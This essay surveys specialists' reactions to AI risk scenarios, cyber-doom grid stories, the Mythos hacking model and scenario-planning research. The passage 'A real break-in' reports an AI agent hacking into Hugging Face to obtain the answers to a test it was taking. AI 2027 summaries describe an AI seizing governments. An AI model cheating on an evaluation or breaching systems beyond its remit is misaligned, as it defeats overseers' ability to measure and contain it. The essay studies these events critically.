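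Specialists disagree about whether the United States and China are in an AI race. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, the guest on *China's Not the Problem. We Are*, finds it hard to call it a race because the two countries want different things from AI. Hao Chen, a research fellow at Harvard, argues in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* that American talk of a race has obscured what the countries are competing over. Chen's work with Meg Rithmire emphasises how widely a country uses AI as well as how advanced its best models are. Wang (2026), in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate*, calls it a modern-day space race and says that both governments see leadership in AI as central to their economic and military power.

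Some of this disagreement is about AI itself. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* points out that armies and economies take a long time to reorganise around a new technology, so AI might not change the balance of power for ten years or more. In *AI 2027*, a lead of a few months is decisive because AI systems do the research, design the weapons and run the factories themselves. A China specialist who says that Beijing isn't racing is speaking within her field, but if she adds that it doesn't need to because AI will spread as slowly as earlier technologies did, she is making a forecast about AI.

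Others object to the premise of these scenarios, so correcting the details about China would not win them over. In Sinica Podcast's *The China Debate We're Not Having*, a panellist introduced as Henry said he had spent much of his youth in Ireland reading science fiction and had never expected its ideas about superhuman machines to become cornerstones of the American debate.

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, Chinese leaders consider going to war if they can't get a mutual slowdown, and the scenario describes them as "prepping to invade Taiwan anyway". American defence officials say that Xi Jinping has ordered his forces to be ready for an invasion by 2027, but a specialist on Taiwan is likely to notice that this is not the same as deciding to invade. The invasion never happens in the story, so cutting the clause would make it only a little less menacing.

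AI safety researchers also criticized the scenario's politics, though their changes would mostly make the story grimmer. In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a writer for MIRI, which Soares heads, expects fiercer competition, less "waking up" and a more impressive China. The writer also thinks the scenario is very wrong to give one company a lead of three months or more over its American rivals. That objection is more fundamental than any about Guangxi, because the committee's choice between racing and slowing down would look very different if five companies were level.

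### What Chinese readers saw

Researchers who searched Chinese-language news sites, forums, video platforms and blogs found nine pieces about *AI 2027* from the first few days after its release. Several left out the rivalry with China, including the most prominent, an article on the news sites Sina Finance and The Paper. Its timeline never mentioned China and ran from the world's most expensive AI in late 2025 to December 2027, when people have only a few months left to control their own future. Someone also uploaded a Chinese-subtitled excerpt from an interview with Kokotajlo and Alexander to the video site Bilibili. The excerpt ended before the section on the race with China, and the rest never appeared.

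The most open discussion was on the question-and-answer site Zhihu, where a thread drew about 155,000 views. Many contributors thought the story was biased against China. Some dismissed it as half science fiction and suspected it was meant to influence American policy. One took it more seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had done well. On Tencent News, a blogger who reached the chapter on China's awakening asked whether China had woken up earlier than the story predicted.

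The complaint of bias is partly justified. In the slowdown ending, the American AI turns out loyal, while the Chinese one offers to betray China for a share of outer space. But in the race ending, Beijing asks for a treaty, and its leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the president that they shouldn't stop while they are winning, and he agrees. A reader who gave up in disgust at the theft of the model would not learn that the Americans make the fatal choice to continue.

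Nine pieces aren't enough to tell why the rivalry is missing. The writers or their editors may have censored it, or the writers may have thought readers cared more about the technology. The piece that retold the politics most faithfully, including Taiwan, called *AI 2027* a science fiction article, which may have made the piece safer to publish. Elsewhere, "science fiction" is usually an insult. Wang attributes the quiet of China's AI debate to control rather than consent, so the lack of detailed rebuttals from specialists inside China is weak evidence of what they think of the story.

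### Accepting the premises and rejecting the ending

Most critics of *AI 2027* argued that AI won't progress so fast. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, also doubts the dates, but in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) he disputed the ending instead. He objected that the leading AI gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. In the scenario, cures exist for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and he found it hard to believe that people with such good medicine would be helpless against a biological attack a year later.

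Buterin listed defences that people are already developing, including cleaner indoor air, tests that tell people within hours that they have an infection, and monitoring that picks up unknown viruses. He guessed that better air could cut the spread of airborne diseases fourfold, prompt quarantine threefold, and a modest immune boost 1.5-fold. Multiplied together, these make an 18-fold reduction. He gave a range of 10 to 20, which he thought would stop even measles.

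His arithmetic works only near the top of the range. Among people without immunity, someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold reduction would cut that to one or fewer, so an outbreak would stop growing or die out. After a tenfold reduction, each patient would still infect 1.2 to 1.8 others, so measles would keep spreading, though far more slowly. A weapon designed by a superintelligence might also spread better than measles.

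Buterin thought that an AI already in a comfortable position might not risk an attack that could partly fail, so the defences only need to make failure likely enough to deter it. He wasn't claiming that people would win, and his argument requires much weaker assumptions about biology than a claim that the defences would save everyone.

Buterin's argument depends on somebody putting up the defences, and he set out three conditions for this. Local authorities, not puppets of the leading AI, must run physical security. The AI must be unable to hack every country's defences at once, and it must not control information so completely that nobody bothers to prepare. He argued that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can put sensors and filters in buildings. But in the race ending of AI 2027, there is no independent second-strongest AI, because a single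 successor has replaced the American and Chinese systems and captured governments and the media.

The argument therefore depends on whether every government would hand over that much control, and how quickly. A historian of government might have more to say about this than a software developer or an AI forecaster, but neither Buterin nor the story covers it in much detail.

Buterin rejected the story's ending, which changed his remedies more than his view of the danger. He still wanted to slow down superintelligence, make AI systems safer and have companies disclose more. But he concluded that racing to beat China is riskier than the story implies, because a single dominant AI would face no rivals that might stop it. He wanted capable AI and defensive technology to spread more widely. He called his own arguments speculative and asked readers not to treat either his or the story's as near-certain.

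### War and the last survivors

*No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), which Marcus published two days after Coxon's posts, separates the claims that Coxon was in a position to make as a former employee from those he wasn't. Marcus believed him about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic privately think. He trusted him much less on how AI would end humanity, because people at those companies have no special expertise in how the world works outside their technical field. Many readers who notice a weak scenario don't make this distinction. Marcus also defended Coxon against false claims about his career.

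Marcus wrote that people who warn of extinction seem to know "not the slightest thing about how war works", although they are in effect imagining a war between humans and machines. He doesn't think machines are trying to take over or will be soon. But even if they were, and nobody unplugged them, he wanted an account of how they would kill every last person, and he had never seen anyone in that camp give a sophisticated one.

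Marcus considered Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the best attempt he knew to make the case that AI might wipe people out. He thought the book had a lot going for it, both as entertaining science fiction and as a call to take AI risk seriously, but he found its account of how AI might wipe people out weak and unconvincing. A review in *The New York Times* was much harsher and likened the book to Scientology. Soares's summary of the same case had moved newcomers at Harvard a good deal, but Marcus had followed these arguments for years.

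Marcus is a cognitive scientist, so war is as far outside his field as it is outside Coxon's. But he picked a step that people who have worked through the problem also find difficult. RAND's team got stuck on how an AI would find and kill isolated communities. *AI 2027* covers this in half a sentence, in which drones kill the people in bunkers and the sailors in submarines. A naval officer reading it would find almost no detail on the part she knows most about.

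The difference between catastrophe and extinction matters most to an author who claims that everyone will die. If a few thousand people survived in submarines and remote valleys, Marcus would be right about extinction, but the event would still be by far the worst in history. Marcus also wants less talk of extinction because he thinks a decade of it has mainly made AI companies richer, by telling investors that the product is powerful, and has drawn attention away from the harm AI already does.

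### What the authors changed

The *AI 2027* website carries dated corrections. In July 2025 the authors moved their median date for a "superhuman coder" back by a year and a half. They define this as an AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. In November they added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year when they published, but that their medians had been somewhat later. In December they replaced an incorrectly generated graph and noted that Lifland's median at publication had been 2030.

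The most likely year and the median can differ a lot. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, smaller chances to later years and none to earlier ones. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance that the event has happened doesn't reach 50% until the end of 2029. The title gave only the most likely year, and many people surely took it to mean "by 2027".

Lifland defended the method in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He granted that vaguer statements are more likely to be true, but thought specific hypotheses were worth having even when each one was unlikely. He and his coauthors had tried to be as plausible as they could at their chosen level of detail. *AI 2027* makes a similar point about its later chapters, in which AI systems outwit people. It compares predicting those systems' strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player, but it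 describes the moves anyway, because the writers would have learned much less from claiming only that the AI would somehow win.

AI 2027 warns that its forecast is much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it, and that progress in 2027 could plausibly be about five times faster or slower than in the story. But readers of the website have to open boxes to see these warnings, while the story states flatly what the General Secretary thinks. In a study by Tenney and colleagues, witnesses lost more credibility over a mistake when they had been sure about it, so the story's mistakes do more damage to its credibility with a China specialist who hasn't read the warnings.

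The race ending evidently reflects some thought about how false alarms weaken later warnings. In it, people remember earlier alarms about AI-made bioweapons and stock market crashes that came to nothing, and everyone else ignores the few suspicious people who notice that the newest AI is gathering power.

### A plan that a critic faulted for its politics

In July 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, published a second long scenario, *AI 2040*. It is also called Plan A because it is meant as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments together delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Thomas Larsen, who also worked on *AI 2027*, told Axios that a "verified slowdown" could spread the most dangerous stage over perhaps a decade instead of a single year (*New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, 2026). Alexander, who helped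 with the writing but isn't a co-author, called a joint system of AI regulation the plan's linchpin in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. He suggested that readers ask of any politician's AI policy whether it is as clear about where everything ends up.

Unlike most frightening stories about AI, *AI 2040* gives a detailed account of what could be done. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman examined that account closely and attacked its politics. He noted that *AI 2040* gives its own plan only a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimates a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or suffer serious damage within ten years. Together, these figures imply a roughly 2% to 8% chance that the two countries sign the deal and it holds for a decade.

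A low probability doesn't count against a recommendation as it does against a forecast. People recommend operations that will probably fail if doing nothing would be worse. The authors call Plan A the least bad plan they know of. Friedman objected that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change the policy depends on.

Friedman thinks Plan A wrongly assumes that a shared fear makes a deal possible. Washington and Beijing could both reasonably fear losing control of AI and still disagree about who should stay ahead. The plan would give China access to algorithms and time to catch up, which would make it attractive in Beijing and unacceptable in Washington. A deal that preserved America's lead would look to Beijing like containment. Better inspections can't solve this, because detecting a violation doesn't give a country a reason to stay in the agreement.

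Friedman also found in the new plan the idea of a Chinese awakening, in which the Communist Party changes its position once it grasps what is at stake. But Chinese leaders might understand the danger and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI that they would have to share and open to foreign inspectors. This criticism applies equally to the "China Wakes Up" chapter of *AI 2027*. The whole plan depends on a disputed judgement about Chinese leaders' motives.

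Friedman also criticised the American half of Plan A, pointing out that a president can't simply order private laboratories and datacentres about, since Congress, the courts and the states all have a say and a treaty needs the Senate's consent. In effect, the plan assumes that America can command its industry as China does and that China will be as open to auditors as America is. It also proposes putting Chinese datacentres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, deliberately exposed so that each side could attack the other's. Friedman objected that Canada and Mongolia are sovereign countries with interests of their own, and that such targets might tempt somebody to strike first in a crisis.

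The technology came up mainly as a question of timing. The plan calls for monitoring about 99% of the world's AI computing power within roughly three years, but by its own assessment much of the necessary work is behind schedule or hasn't begun. Friedman accepted that large datacentres and advanced chip factories are fairly easy to observe.

Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he had already revised his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt Plan A. He calls the method of writing a policy out step by step "scenario scrutiny", and Friedman's review is perhaps the best argument for it. A bare recommendation that America and China slow down together would not have prompted his specific objections about Mongolia and the Senate, or a better idea. Friedman proposed starting with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. Examples include crisis hotlines,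 advance notice of large projects, shared tests for the most dangerous abilities, and a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons.

Governments had already taken a small step of that sort. Wang reports that Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026 produced few results, one of which was an agreement to cooperate on AI "guardrails".

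## How security and infrastructure specialists have responded in public

Stories about hackers bringing down a country are much older than stories about AI doing it. In 1994 the futurist Alvin Toffler predicted that terrorists wouldn't need to blow up the World Trade Center, because they could shut down America's banks by feeding signals into computers from Libya or Tehran. He quoted a former senior intelligence official who claimed to need only $1 million and 20 people to "shut down America". In 2010 Richard Clarke and Robert Knake imagined a cyberattack that destroyed or seriously disrupted all of America's infrastructure in 15 minutes and killed thousands.

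Sean Lawson, the communication researcher who later studied the audience of *American Blackout*, collected many such stories. In *Beyond Cyber-Doom* (2011), he argued that people told them partly out of frustration that the public and officials were ignoring computer security, and partly because they believed fear persuades better than rational discussion.

### From a blackout to a collapse

Lawson granted, for the sake of argument, that hackers could cut off power, water and finance across a country. He disputed that people would then panic or freeze and that the economy, or even civilisation, would collapse.

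Military planners made the same assumption in the 1920s, when they expected bombing to paralyse modern cities. Blackouts in New York in the 1930s caused little disorder, but the planners answered that a deliberate attack would be different. The Second World War destroyed more cities than any other conflict, yet looting was not a serious problem. Britain, Germany and Italy all generated more electricity during the war. Within a day of the atomic bomb, people in Hiroshima had restored power to some areas, and employees of 12 banks had gathered in one branch and begun making payments. The American military feared that civilians would collapse after a nuclear attack, so it paid for research on disasters. The researchers repeatedly found that group panic is rare and that survivors quickly start helping one another.

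Johansmeyer's *Lights Out* (2025) updated the record. When he worked in insurance, people who saw how little damage cyberattacks had done to power grids would ask him, "What about riots?" The table gives his figures for some of the best-known blackouts.

| Blackout | People without power | How long | Riots |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1977 | 9 million | 25 hours | Yes |
| Northeastern US and Canada, 2003 | 50 million | At least 29 hours | No |
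| Louisiana, 2021 (Hurricane Ida) | Over 1 million households | More than a week for many | No |
| Ukraine, 2015 (cyberattack) | 230,000 | 1 to 6 hours | No |

Riots may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage from New York's 1977 blackout. The city had lost power in 1965 without any riots, and Johansmeyer thinks that existing grievances matter more than a blackout's size or length.

He also criticised a 2015 scenario by the insurer Lloyd's of London and Cambridge University, in which a cyberattack cuts off power to 93 million people and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. The 2003 blackout affected more than half as many people and cost under $10 billion. That comparison is a little unfair, because the cost also depends on how long the power is off. The record covers blackouts lasting from hours to a few weeks, and no large, rich country has ever lost power everywhere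 for months.

Officials seem to have found the stories more convincing than Lawson did. He thought they had helped bring about a White House "cybersecurity czar" and the military's Cyber Command, and he saw their influence in a senator's proposal for an internet "kill switch". In his view, talk of war and disaster pushed policy towards military control, although most attacks were crime, spying or protest. He also thought it drew attention away from the dull work of repairing ageing equipment. But Estonia, Georgia and Google all suffered attacks in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the policy came from the stories. Lawson still wanted governments to prepare for a large attack.

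### Grid specialists read *Lights Out*

Lawson questioned whether a blackout would lead to collapse, but grid specialists mostly question whether hackers could cause such a blackout in the first place. Ted Koppel, a former television presenter, gave them a prominent claim to dispute in his October 2015 bestseller *Lights Out*. He warned that a cyberattack was likely to black out much of the United States, perhaps for months, and that nobody had prepared for the aftermath.

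Gerry Cauley, who ran the organisation that sets reliability standards for the North American grid, called a nationwide blackout "extremely unlikely" in a webcast covered by Dark Reading's *Lights Out*. Caitlin Durkovich of the Department of Homeland Security called it "implausible". They pointed out that companies use different equipment and that operators can switch to manual control. Cauley also corrected the journalist Ted Koppel, who had said that the federal government couldn't impose protections on the industry. A federal regulator can direct Cauley's organisation to adopt a standard.

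Ted Koppel's *Lights Out* warns of a cyberattack on the US power grid. Ben Rothke, a security specialist, called it "Chicken Little meets the power grid" in a review for Palo Alto Networks' *The Cybersecurity Canon* (2015). He mainly objected that Koppel never explained how the attack would happen. Koppel had asked a Harvard researcher to check draft chapters and interview transcripts, but admitted he didn't always take the advice. He also told an interviewer that he had not spoken to any penetration testers (people who break into systems with the owner's permission) from the power industry. Rothke considered that omission the book's fundamental problem. Any journalist might get an engineering detail wrong, but Koppel could easily have called the people who test the grid's defences.

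Other specialists were kinder. In *Electric Sector Cyber Security*, a trade journal article, the lawyer Schneider credited Koppel with raising a serious subject in unusual depth but found that he "gets some fundamental things wrong". A blog post by the network equipment maker Cisco noted that Koppel and *American Blackout* both simply assume that the grid has been down for months, the step the industry disputes. The post also called the industry "too smug" about systems it believes are safe because they aren't connected to the internet.

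Rothke's demand for a "how" creates the problem that Nielsen described, since a convincing answer could help an attacker. But Koppel could have answered his critics without giving instructions for an attack. Durkovich gave two reasons for doubt in a few sentences, and Koppel could have explained just as generally why varied equipment and manual control wouldn't be enough.

Events soon undercut some of the critics as well. Techdirt's *Ted Koppel Writes Entire Book* mocked Koppel for not consulting experts and added that hackers had never taken down any part of the electrical grid. Weeks later, in December 2015, hackers cut off power in parts of Ukraine.

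In *Ten Years After Ukraine's Power Grid Cyberattack*, Robert M. Lee and Tim Conway look back on an attack they helped to investigate. Lee runs Dragos, which sells security for industrial systems, and Conway trains people in the same field. They credit the recovery within six hours to operators who still knew how to run the grid by hand, much as Durkovich had said American operators would. But the Ukrainian companies did without automation for almost a year. Lee and Conway were frustrated when Americans responded in early 2016 that "it can't happen here", and they praise the power company bosses who said publicly that it could.

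The attack did not persuade specialists of the outcome Koppel described. In 2018, after the government described Russian intrusions into American utilities, Lee told CIO Dive that the intrusions were "incredibly concerning" but that images of imminent blackouts misrepresented them. A year later, his colleague Selena Larson said that squirrels and other small animals were a much larger threat to the North American grid than hackers, according to Tom's Guide's *Hackers Can't Cause Crippling Blackouts, Expert Says*.

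### Extinction as "sci-fi"

Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher who advises OpenAI on risk, called the extinction arguments "sci-fi" in September 2026. He also told the Associated Press, in an article carried by ABC News, that they appeal to "a certain childish style of thinking". He thought AI companies were drawn to them because they help recruit certain kinds of people.

In the remarks the article quotes, he describes the people who believe the arguments and the companies that benefit from them, but he doesn't say which step in the arguments is wrong. He may have given reasons that the reporters left out. From these remarks, a reader can't tell whether he doubts that AI systems could break into important computers, which he is very well placed to judge, or that break-ins could lead to everyone's death. The second question involves biology, war and politics, on which he is presumably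 as much a layman as Coxon.

### What specialists made of Mythos

Specialists gave more precise answers when they had an actual system to discuss. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, described its hacking skills as a leap, and gave it only to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Officials in several countries met banks to assess the danger, and the White House considered rules for releasing new models. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reports that people who work in security were calmer. Isaac Evans, head of the software security firm Semgrep, saw "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how these abilities would work in practice.

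The security expert Bruce Schneier called the Claude Mythos launch "very much a PR play", according to Security Point Break's *Bruce Schneier Pushes Back on Claude Mythos Cyber Hype* (2026). But he also said that AI systems were already "superhumanly good" at finding and exploiting flaws. He was disputing the claim that Mythos was new, and someone who read only the "PR play" remark would have badly underestimated how capable he thought AI was.

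In June the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). The review separates finding weaknesses in software from exploiting them, because an attacker has to do both. Epoch combined about 15 tests of exploiting known weaknesses and found that Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months), while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

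The evidence on finding weaknesses was harder to interpret. Across 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was giving its partners up to $100 million of free use, so they may have found more flaws because they were looking much harder. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than earlier tools. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos as good as elite human researchers, though it found no new kinds of flaw.

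So Schneier was largely right about finding flaws, which earlier systems already did well, but wrong about exploiting them. Epoch also found that some of the disagreement arose because Mythos Preview had two versions, and some people who thought it no better than GPT-5.5 had seen results for the earlier, weaker one. Epoch concluded that the abilities were not just "hype", and that if everyone had them, companies would need to fix flaws much faster to prevent a big rise in successful attacks.

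Britain's AI Security Institute called Mythos a "step up", but the reporter Tom Quinn noted that, despite the model's good scores, the institute couldn't determine whether it could meaningfully attack well-defended systems. This resembles Evans's doubt and the grid engineers' old objection that a flaw in one place doesn't amount to a national blackout.

### A real break-in

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into Hugging Face to get the answers to a test of hacking skills it was taking. OpenAI had loosened some of its models' safeguards for the test. The known damage was small. Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data. In the title of *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) applied "science fiction", the usual dismissal of AI risk scenarios, to a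 real event.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, asked several specialists what to make of it:

- Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, denied that the agent had gone "rogue". It did what OpenAI asked by cheating, and letting it get so far was "probably slightly reckless".
- Stephen Casper, who teaches public policy at Harvard, thought OpenAI had neither contained nor monitored the agent well.
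- Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety group Apollo Research, thought "rogue" fitted in the sense that the agent did something OpenAI clearly hadn't intended.
- Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work at Meta, called such tests normal but expected people to look back on the incident as "an inflection point in AI safety".

By late August OpenAI itself was calling the incident a "warning shot", according to Muncaster (2026), in *OpenAI*.

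A company's failure to contain its own agent in a badly secured test is also evidence for Coxon's complaint that AI companies are careless under pressure. But if the cause was poor security, ordinary precautions might be enough to prevent a repeat, and Saxe suggested cutting the test environment off from the outside world. One break-in cannot settle whether such precautions will still work when agents are much more capable, which is the dispute that matters for the AI risk argument.

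Nobody Stokel-Walker quoted doubted that the break-in happened or that an AI system could do it. They argued about blame, the word "rogue" and what the event meant for the future. If someone had published the same events as a story a year earlier, a security engineer could have objected that no company would run the test that way. Foolish decisions that people make in real life can look like poor research in a fictional scenario.

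Incidents seem to persuade specialists more than stories do, but mostly about the step that the incident demonstrates. The Ukrainian blackout showed that hackers could cut off a city's power, yet Lee and Larson still rejected the scenario of a months-long national blackout. Guerrero-Saade made his remark two months after the Hugging Face break-in, which evidently hadn't persuaded him that AI could cause extinction. Rasmussen, the virologist, likewise took the break-outs seriously but dismissed the pandemic stories. These are a few people whom reporters chose to quote or who chose to write, and no study has tracked specialists' opinions before and after an incident.

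Incidents can also reassure people. The Ukrainian attack lasted hours, and Johansmeyer uses it as evidence that cyberattacks do little lasting harm. He objects to treating every near miss as proof that a disaster is coming, since the same event could also have been milder. In April 2022 hackers tried and failed to cut off power to about 2 million Ukrainians. He counts this as a success for the defenders, but someone who worries about the grid may notice that the target was almost nine times as large as in 2015.

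### Right about the past, perhaps wrong about AI

Three decades without a catastrophe support critics of cyber-doom scenarios, but less strongly than they seem to. If the chance of a national blackout by cyberattack had been 5% every year, there would still have been about a 21% chance of seeing none in 30 years. The record also covers human attackers using the tools of their day.

The critics' explanations are better evidence than the record, and AI could undermine some of them. Larson argued that an attack doesn't spread easily from one site to others because it needs months or years of planning and tools made for that site. AI systems that do skilled work quickly and cheaply could make it much easier to prepare many attacks at once. Durkovich's two reasons for confidence were the variety of equipment and manual control. Lee and Conway say that the variety is shrinking as companies standardise.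 Manual control depends on companies keeping staff who know how to do it.

The argument about panic holds up better, because people's behaviour in a blackout probably doesn't depend much on whether a human or an AI caused it. Planners in the 1930s said that deliberate bombing would be different, which is a reason to doubt the same claim about an AI attack. But a new weapon can do far more damage even if people go on behaving well. Hiroshima was a single city, and its recovery doesn't show that a country could cope with losing hundreds at once.

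The evidence on AI and hacking is also changing quickly. foxphilip points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed the danger in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 and described real incidents in 2026, including states using AI for partly autonomous attacks. In September 2026, Lee warned in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI* that attackers were already operating inside industrial systems and that companies were adding AI to those systems faster than they were learning to monitor them. His company sells that monitoring, so he has an interest in the warning, but he also spent years telling people that the grid was not about to go down, which makes him harder to dismiss as an alarmist.

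## What scenario planners have learned about plausibility

Scenario planners, most of whom work for companies or governments, have spent more than fifty years trying to get sceptical experts to take unwelcome stories seriously. The oil company Shell made the method famous. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

*Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises* (Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard method of scenario planning. A team picks an issue, lists the forces that could affect it and groups them into clusters, with arrows to show what causes what. For each cluster, the team works out the two most extreme outcomes it still finds plausible. It then crosses the two clusters that are most uncertain and matter most to make a grid of four boxes, and writes a story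 for each box. A team planning for AI might choose the speed of progress and whether governments cooperate. One story would combine fast progress with cooperation, another fast progress with rivalry, and so on.

Scenario planners usually don't assign probabilities to their stories. Wright and Goodwin, in *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, explain that nobody can check a probability for an event without precedent, so nobody knows how far to trust it. They also accept that each detailed story has an "infinitesimal likelihood", since it is one of very many possible combinations. A specialist who objects that a planner's story is wildly improbable is therefore making a point the planner already accepts.

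Scenario planners write several stories because a single one is too persuasive. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that imagining a chain of events makes it seem more likely, and rival stories are meant to stop people becoming attached to any one of them. Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work in the 1970s, wanted three stories and never more than four, according to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001). He thought that managers who saw only two would settle on a midpoint between them.

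### Whether readers hear "plausible" as planners mean it

Scenario planners have argued that probabilities tie people to what has happened before, while asking what is plausible lets them consider more extreme futures. Derbyshire and colleagues, who cite Rafael Ramírez and Cynthia Selin's 2014 comparison of plausibility and probability among the works behind this view, doubted that the word "plausible" has this effect. They tested it on 264 people with degrees but no special expertise. Each person saw diagrams of what drives British house prices and COVID deaths, then gave a high and a low value for a date some months ahead. Some were asked for "probable" values, others for "plausible" or "surprising" ones. The table shows the average gap between the high and low values, combining the simple and complex diagrams.

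| Word in the question | Gap in median house price | Gap in monthly COVID deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Probable | about £76,000 | about 5,100 |
| Plausible | about £91,000 | about 7,400 |
| Surprising | about £193,000 | about 25,000 |

The small difference between "probable" and "plausible" could be chance for COVID deaths and was borderline significant for house prices. "Surprising" clearly widened both. Many readers may therefore take an author who calls an AI scenario only plausible to mean that it is fairly likely. Specialists may distinguish the two ideas more sharply, but this experiment didn't include any.

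Planners also have trouble deciding what counts as plausible. In workshops that Wright or Goodwin ran, employees of a large British defence company sometimes proposed scenarios with meteor strikes or alien invasions. The standard method excludes both because nothing happening now leads to them, although meteors do hit the Earth. Plausibility in this sense measures how well a story connects to the present. An AI catastrophe scenario can easily pass that test if its author supplies enough links, and still be very unlikely.

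Wright and Goodwin suggest that a team start with the worst outcome it has considered, make it more extreme, and ask whether anything could cause it. The team repeats this until nobody can think of a cause, then writes down why. Wright and Goodwin cite an experiment in which people thought of more causes for an event when they imagined that it had already happened. A virologist could use this method for a pandemic, much as RAND's sceptics did for extinction, and any mistakes in the resulting scenario would be her own rather than someone else's.

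### Shell's accurate scenarios

In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) describes how his team at Shell foresaw the oil shock of the 1970s and found that foreseeing it was not enough. In September 1972 the team presented a set of scenarios in which oil supply would be disrupted and prices would rise sharply by the end of 1975. The planners had worked out what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for example, would soon earn more than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave oil in the ground than to sell it and bank the money.

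Most managers expected oil demand to keep growing smoothly. Wack's team wrote a second family of scenarios with this smooth growth and spelled out what would have to go right. One scenario needed what the planners called three miracles: exploration would have to succeed everywhere, producing countries would have to pump out their only valuable resource to suit their customers, and no war or accident could interrupt supply, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each oil province a 30% chance of yielding enough. Even with only three provinces, the chance that all would yield enough was under 3% if their outcomes were independent.

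Wack had used the conjunction rule to challenge the comfortable story. People who warn about AI usually have to defend a long series of steps, but a sceptic's expectation that all will be well can also depend on many steps. An author could ask a sceptical grid engineer to list what has to keep working for her to be right. This fails if any one of several safeguards would be enough, because each extra safeguard then makes her story more likely.

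Audiences appreciated the presentations, meetings ran unusually long, and Shell's top managers decided to adopt the method more widely. But over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres acted on what they had heard. Wack concluded that managers act on a mental picture of how their world works, and that a story that doesn't change that picture has little effect, like "water on a stone".

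In 1973 he rebuilt the scenarios around those pictures. Every main scenario now included the disruption, and the planners compared Shell to a canoeist who hears rapids around the bend. They told the people who found and pumped oil that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told the refiners and shippers that they were about to join a low-growth industry. For managers who still thought the crisis was far off, the team added two "phantom" scenarios that delayed it by five and fifteen years, so that Shell could work out how much it would regret preparing too early.

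Wack also thought that a set of scenarios should include one without surprises, even though such futures rarely happen, because managers who don't recognise their own outlook in any of the scenarios will feel threatened and reject the whole exercise. Few published warnings about AI include a scenario that matches what the specialist already expects, such as one in which progress stalls or the safeguards work.

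The evidence that the redesign worked is thin. The oil embargo began in October 1973, and Wack himself says it convinced any managers who still had doubts. He was also describing his own success. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, instead attribute the first failure to a small group of planners in London who wrote the early scenarios without involving enough senior leaders. They say later scenarios that the leaders shared ownership of had far more effect, though these were perhaps less farsighted.

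Wack's advice is also dangerous, because a story built around what a virologist already believes will persuade her more easily whether or not it is true. Shell's planners were right about oil, but Schoemaker and Phadnis note that the company failed to foresee the fall of the Berlin Wall in 1989.

Schoemaker and Phadnis also describe a more recent project on electric lorries at an American transport company. The managers enjoyed debating their scenarios but then hesitated to show them to the company's top executives. A senior engineer who had helped to write the scenarios found them plausible, but feared that they would "come across as fiction". He explained that people in his profession learn to argue from evidence and data. Some specialists who call AI scenarios science fiction may also object to the story form rather than to any step in the story. If so, correcting the mistakes would not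 satisfy them.

### What scenarios do to experts' estimates

Schoemaker published some of the first experiments on scenario planning in 1993. Business students gave ranges for quantities such as a company's profit margin before and after working with scenarios, and their ranges became wider. He thought this happened because people find detailed stories too believable, so several such stories can offset their overconfidence in their own forecasts.

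In a note to *Scenario Planning*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review, Schoemaker reports that asking people to give reasons for very extreme outcomes could instead shrink their ranges, because they didn't believe the reasons. A far-fetched AI catastrophe scenario may likewise make a specialist more confident that nothing of the kind will happen, even if she finds no factual mistake in it.

A second experiment, by Kuhn and Sniezek in 1996, found that scenarios made psychology students more confident in their forecasts. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (2014), Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues instead studied experts making real recommendations. They ran day-long workshops for American transport agencies, which had invited executives, planners and others who knew the region to advise on investments such as highways and ports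 over 30 years. The experts gave their views before working through a scenario, after working through it, and again after hearing about all the scenarios.

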